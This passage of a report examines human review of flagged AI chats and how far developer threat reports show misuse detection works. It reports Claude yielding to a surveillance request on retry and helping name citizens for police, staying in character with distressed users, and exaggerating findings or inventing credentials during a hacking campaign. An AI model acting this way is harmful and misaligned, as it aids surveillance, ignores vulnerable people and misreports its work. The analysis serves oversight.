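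There is less evidence on counselling and exposure limits. Steiger and colleagues (2021) had to rely partly on research into other jobs in their review, *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*. If the finding about journalists applies to reviewers, keeping them off disturbing material on most days might help more than shortening each day's session. Counselling has to be confidential to be useful, since a contractor who fears losing the job may not tell an employer's counsellor about nightmares.

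Anthropic warns applicants for its child safety analyst jobs that they will regularly see sexual material involving minors, and promises them "wellness resources and support". It also prefers candidates who have designed or evaluated such support for reviewers. OpenAI warns applicants for its escalation analyst jobs about disturbing content but doesn't mention any specific help in the advertisement. It may well provide some, since job advertisements don't always list every benefit.

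### How quotas, secrecy and turnover affect accuracy

A quota can make careful reading impossible. A Sama labeller who had to read 250 passages in nine hours had just over two minutes for each, counting break time. Many adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, and some passages were longer. Sama put the number at 70 passages, which would allow nearly eight minutes for each. OpenAI said it had not set any productivity targets, but a contractor can set its own.

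An accuracy target can mislead too. Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* in 2019 that Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, who worked for the outsourcing firm Cognizant, had a 95% accuracy target. Facebook measured their accuracy by having someone check a sample of their decisions. In the worked example, a reviewer who dismissed every conversation the classifier flagged would be right 99.9% of the time and would catch no real cases. Even after the reasoning monitor has removed most false flags, that reviewer would be right 92% of the time. A developer that pays an outsourcing firm for speed and overall accuracy therefore rewards it for dismissing cases. The developer needs a separate target for the share of real cases that reviewers catch.

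Secrecy agreements protect users by forbidding reviewers to discuss their chats. But an agreement that also covers working conditions hides bad quotas and bad criteria. The public knows about Project Lily because someone leaked documents, and about the disagreement over Van Rootselaar's account because people spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. A narrower agreement could protect users' words while letting reviewers describe their targets, training and injuries to a doctor, a union or a regulator.

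Some workers do not know where their material comes from. In 2019, Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio without telling them how it had obtained the recordings (Fortune, 2025). Not knowing a text's source makes it harder for a reviewer to judge whether the author was joking, writing fiction or making a threat.

Turnover leaves teams with fewer experienced reviewers. If reviewers need three months to become proficient and all leave after a year, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time. New reviewers are less likely to recognise a banned user's habits or the standard excuses of a criminal group. A whole team can lose their jobs at once when a contract is lost, as at Sama, and they may lose their counselling too.

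### What moderators demand and how employers reply

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) follows some of them. In April 2025, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, launched a wider alliance of moderators' unions in the same city.

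The alliance wants living wages, secure contracts, limits on daily exposure to traumatic material and an end to unrealistic quotas. It also wants mental health support to continue after people leave the job, which would have helped the moderators who were still ill a year later. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem makes a similar demand after Sama's latest cuts. It says Meta and Sama should both take responsibility in proportion to their actual control over the work.

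Employers mostly reply that they already require decent treatment. Meta says its contracts oblige suppliers to provide counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare, and that the suppliers pay above the local industry standard. It also lets reviewers blur images, mute sound and view material in black and white. OpenAI told AFP it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing.

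The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a developer's contract can require counselling while a worker's quota leaves no time to use it. Independent inspections with published results would show which rules suppliers follow. The demand for shared responsibility is harder to reconcile with outsourcing, because developers usually pay the supplier to take on an employer's duties as well as the work.

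### Whether better filters spare the reviewers

Hash-matching software can already recognise a known abuse image without anyone having to see it again. In some workplaces, software has also begun to replace moderators. TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over plans to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors.

Better filtering can make each day worse for the reviewers who remain. In the worked example, the monitor cuts the number of reviewers from about 1,190 to 13, but the number of real cases that reach them falls only from 90 a day to 86. Each reviewer then sees six or seven real cases a day instead of one every 13 working days.

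Not all real cases are upsetting. An illicit order for magnetic sensors, for example, is unlikely to distress a reviewer. False flags can be upsetting because they include survivors' accounts of abuse and detailed descriptions of violence in fiction. The monitor removes most of them, which benefits reviewers.

Whether concentrating the work does more harm overall depends on how the harm builds up. If each disturbing case adds the same small risk, 13 people suffer about as much in total as 1,190 would have. If people can cope with one case a fortnight but not with six a day, concentrating the work causes illness that spreading it out would have avoided. Spence and colleagues found in their survey that distress rises with exposure, but their results don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

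A developer that saves the wages of more than 1,000 reviewers can afford to protect the reviewers it still employs. It would need 43 reviewers instead of 13 to limit each one to two real cases a day. Each would read about 25 conversations in roughly two hours and could spend the rest of the day on appeals, training or checking the software's decisions.

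## How much the developers' threat reports prove

Employing more reviewers on better terms is easier to justify if they find misuse that software alone would miss. Most of the public evidence that they do comes from the developers' own threat reports, and each developer chooses which cases to include.

### What each company publishes

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had disrupted five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks. It usually describes who was behind an operation, how they behaved, what they asked the model for and what effect they had. It often reproduces public posts that readers can look up.

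OpenAI also points out what it could not establish. Its February 2026 report describes users, probably in China, who drafted flattering emails under the name of a Hong Kong company, offering American state officials consulting work. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails.

Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, covered a few cases, including a company that sold political influence to clients. The August 2025 report was mostly about cybercrime, and the November report described a single espionage campaign. The September 2026 report is much larger and covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and model copying. For many cases it lists web domains or server addresses that other companies can search for.

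For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat analysts started with government-backed groups they already tracked and looked at how those groups used Gemini. They could therefore compare countries, and found that Iranian groups used it most. But this method cannot find a group that nobody is tracking.

Microsoft has also sued a group that it calls Storm-2139 over stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service, and in February 2025 it named four of the alleged members. Defendants in a lawsuit can challenge the evidence, which people named in a threat report usually cannot do.

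| | Where the reports start | What is most useful | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individual operations | Public posts that readers can check | How it found most operations |
| Anthropic | Individual operations | Technical indicators and admitted failures | How it found most operations |
| Google | Groups it already tracks | Comparisons between countries | Misuse by unknown groups |
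| Microsoft | Known groups and a lawsuit | Named defendants | How often its reviewers find misuse |

None of the four companies gives the number of flags that people had to read to find these cases.

### How 51 cases began

The most direct way to see what flags contribute is to check how each investigation started. The table below covers all 44 cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report and all seven in OpenAI's February 2026 report. It follows four rules:

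- A case counts as an automated flag if the company credits a classifier or its "internal detections".
- It counts as an internal investigation if the company credits only its own investigations.
- It counts as a tip if another company or an outside researcher supplied the lead.
- If the company writes only that it "identified" or "discovered" the activity, the origin counts as not stated.

Each of the seven Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude is a separate case.

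| Type of case | Cases | Automated flag | Internal investigation | Outside tip | Open sources | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hacking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic: influence | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic: surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Anthropic: conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic: biology | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic: fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
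| Anthropic: model copying | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI: all types | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 51 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

The companies explain how only 15 of the 51 cases began. Three of those began with a flag, nine with an internal investigation and three with a tip.

Only the chikungunya case clearly shows a flag leading to human review and then to an investigation. If Anthropic had not investigated after the classifier blocked the request, it might not have found the platform behind it.

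The other two flag cases are the Malaysian election platform and the Russian state media accounts. Anthropic credits both to "internal detections", which could include a search that an analyst designed. Flags may also have prompted some of the nine internal investigations. Flags could therefore have started anywhere from one to 48 of the 51 cases, because the other three began with tips.

Anthropic says in general terms that it looks for irregular account activity to find model copying. If that statement is enough to count all seven copying cases as detected automatically, the number of flag cases rises from three to ten.

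Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations, but doesn't explain how it found any of the ten surveillance operations. Secrecy may be more important in some surveillance cases, for example to protect a source. But the difference may also come from how Anthropic wrote the report, since the section on influence operations is the only one where it promises to explain how it found each case.

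A flag can also help after an investigation has begun. In the radar-jamming case, which Anthropic credits to an internal investigation, flagged content helped link the user to Chinese military research institutions. Counting only how cases began leaves out that contribution.

### The cases that readers never see

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This selection could make flags look less useful than they are. In a made-up example, flags lead a company to 900 ordinary cases, and investigators find 100 unusual ones without flags. If the company publishes 2% of the ordinary cases and 30% of the unusual ones, 18 of the 48 published cases will have begun with a flag, which is 38%, compared with 90% of all cases.

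Neither company estimates how many operations it missed, but dates in the September report give some idea of how long an operation can last before Anthropic stops it. One user helped to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the company acted at least nine weeks after the vote.

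Anthropic says it disrupted the French advertising agency's fake news sites "early", before they had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency had registered the sites' domains in mid-2025, months before the earliest date Anthropic could have acted. The claim is reasonable if "early" refers to the size of the audience, but not if it refers to time.

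In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build software designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the service had already installed the software on its own computers with a local AI model. The case is good evidence that investigators can recognise such work, but they did not stop the service from using the software.

Anthropic also reports that it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one copying case. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 did not exist when the reporting period began, and the general public cannot use Mythos. The report also would not include any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

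### Estimates of uplift

Anthropic writes that a lone hacktivist, criminals and a spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is a plausible interpretation, but nobody ran the same campaigns without Claude for comparison. A skilled hacker may give an AI agent a job they could do themselves because the agent is quicker.

A controlled study could measure how much the model helps by giving people of known ability the same task and letting only half of them use it. The new tests Anthropic published alongside the report include working out where people are from fragments of information and engineering a drone to hit a moving target. These tests measure what its models can do in simulations, but not how much the models help a particular person.

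The report's general claims also need checking against its cases. In its summary of the hacking cases, Anthropic says none depended on an entirely new technique. Yet it also says the hacktivist broke into websites mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Both statements can be true if "technique" means a general type of attack, but someone who read only the summary could underestimate what the hacktivist had found.

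### What the companies gain

A developer that exposes a hacker looks vigilant, and if it reports that its model did most of the hacking, the model looks powerful too. Anthropic has a further commercial interest in the copying cases because the companies it accuses are its competitors.

OpenAI more often emphasises how little an operation achieved. In its February report, OpenAI concludes that AI-generated text probably did not determine whether posts attracted attention. The Rybar tweets support this conclusion, but it also suits OpenAI, whose product generated them.

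Admissions of failure are more believable because they are embarrassing. Anthropic reports that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but gave way when the user tried again, and helped produce guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In another, it complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Anthropic also reports that on the fake dating apps, Claude stayed in character even when people told it they were seriously ill or in distress.

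Publishing such failures gives critics and plaintiffs material to use against the developer. A developer that publishes no threat reports avoids this but may have just as much misuse, so the number of cases a developer reports is a poor measure of how unsafe its product is.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work and said that a small number of the attacks succeeded.

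Security researchers questioned this almost immediately. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Goodin of Ars Technica quoted several. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, wondered why attackers were getting so much better results from these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers had not invented anything new.

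Critics also wanted technical evidence, because the report contained no server addresses or malware samples that other defenders could look for in their own systems. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic did not answer a request for more technical information. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He was not a neutral critic, since Meta released open models itself.

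Anthropic corrected one error, changing its description of the attackers' activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate would have suggested a far larger operation. Anthropic otherwise kept to its account. It said it had notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and was publishing the case to help others defend themselves. Anthropic had also acknowledged in the original report that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that did not work.

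In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that the same way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. Models have also become much more capable, so the objection that they could not do this work is weaker than it was in 2025. The objection about evidence still stands, because only Anthropic could examine the records behind the 80 to 90% figure. The newer report does include addresses, domains and malware names for many of its hacking cases, which is the kind of detail critics had asked for.

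### What outsiders have confirmed

Other organisations have confirmed parts of several cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on how attackers stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi, and Anthropic says the Russian espionage group it reported on used the same method. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance company's product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic later saw a user building a system with very similar features.

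OpenAI's February report describes people using ChatGPT to run a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover victims' money. The FBI had already issued a public warning about the scam, which is good evidence that it was real. But OpenAI could not verify how much money the scammers had taken, because the figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

A match with public reporting can also be misleading. The Chinese user behind the campaign against Takaichi claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported that hoax in October 2023. The match confirms that the hoax happened, but the user could have read about it and claimed credit. OpenAI accepts that it cannot link the account that posted the obituary to any particular operation.

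Outsiders can check websites, malware and social media posts, but without the company's records they cannot check how a case began, how much the model contributed or how many similar cases went unnoticed.

### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic withholds the scientists' names in its biology cases because naming them or their laboratories could put them at risk. It also leaves out the biological agents and research techniques. Both omissions are justified, since a reader can judge whether Anthropic was right to ban someone without learning how to make a virus more dangerous.

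Details about detection can also help attackers. If a company explained which pattern had exposed a network of accounts, the next operator could avoid it. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving some information only to those who can act on it. In the dating app case, for example, it published some domains and gave Apple and Google the details of how the apps had evaded their reviews.

None of this justifies withholding totals. An attacker would learn very little from knowing that reviewers had read 40,000 flags in six months and confirmed 3,000. Detection rates are more sensitive, because a low figure for one type of misuse could attract people to it. A company could publish one combined rate and give the breakdown to an auditor.

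### The figures that would help

The number of flags reviewed and the share confirmed would show how much private text people read for each real case. In the worked example, reviewers read about 1,086 conversations a day, and 86 of them, or 8%, are real cases. The share confirmed should not be the only target. If the company made its filter stricter and reviewers read 200 conversations and confirmed 50, the share would rise to 25%, but reviewers would miss 36 of those 86 real cases.

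An average time to action can be misleading. Suppose reviewers decide 95 of 100 urgent cases in an hour each and take a week to decide each of the other five. The average is about nine hours, though no case took close to nine hours. A company should publish the median and the times for the slowest cases, because one of those cases could involve a user who is about to attack someone.

The number of cases everyone missed is much harder to measure. In the worked example, the classifier misses ten real cases among almost 100 million conversations. An auditor would have to read about 30 million unflagged conversations chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them.

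Outside tips offer an easier way to estimate this. Suppose outsiders tell a company about 20 real operations, and its software had already flagged 12 of them. That suggests the software catches about 60% of such operations. If it flagged 60 in total, there were probably about 100. The estimate is only reliable if outsiders are equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged operations, and they probably notice those with public websites more often. The companies could still easily publish the overlap. For the three cases in the table that began with a tip, neither company says whether its software had already flagged the accounts.

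Planted test cases measure the reviewers as well as the software. If a company plants 200 cases and its staff catch 180, the true detection rate is probably between 85 and 93%. If it plants only 20 and they catch 18, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97%. Outsiders should write some of the cases, because a company's own staff tend to imitate misuse they have already seen.

Outsiders have already run a similar test on one of OpenAI's safeguards. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent account received an alert about these conversations. The result is informative despite the small sample, because if OpenAI's system sent alerts in a fifth of such cases, there would be only about a 5% chance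 of getting none from 13 accounts.

That test covered messages to parents and did not examine the staff who investigate threats of violence. Outsiders could not safely test those staff in the same way, because a convincing fake plan to attack a school might bring armed police to the tester's home. The company would have to agree to the test and make sure someone could stop a referral to the police in time.

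An independent auditor could check the other figures. For example, the auditor could have a second team judge a random sample of the flags that reviewers had dismissed, without seeing the first decision. The auditor would need access to private conversations, under the same confidentiality rules as the reviewers, but could publish the results without quoting anyone.

### What OpenAI has promised

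OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. The report will cover violence prevention and "other community safety issues", and explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to them. According to Rijo, it will also describe new safeguards and policy changes.

| Figure | What it would tell readers | OpenAI's commitment |
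|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | How much people read | Not specified |
| Share confirmed | How often the flags are right | Not specified |
| Time to action | Whether reviewers act soon enough | Not specified |
| Planted cases caught | How much software and staff miss | Not specified |
| Independent audit | Whether the figures are reliable | None reported |
| Anonymised examples | What violent misuse looks like | Promised |

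The report could still include any of the first four figures, because OpenAI says it will address how well the company's safeguards work. But OpenAI has committed only to sharing "meaningful findings", so it can decide what to include. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

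The promised examples will have the same weakness as the cases in the threat reports if OpenAI chooses them itself. It could reduce this weakness by drawing some examples at random from all the cases that reviewers closed in the six months, including those they dismissed. It could also choose its measures before it knows the results, and keep them in the second edition even if the numbers get worse.
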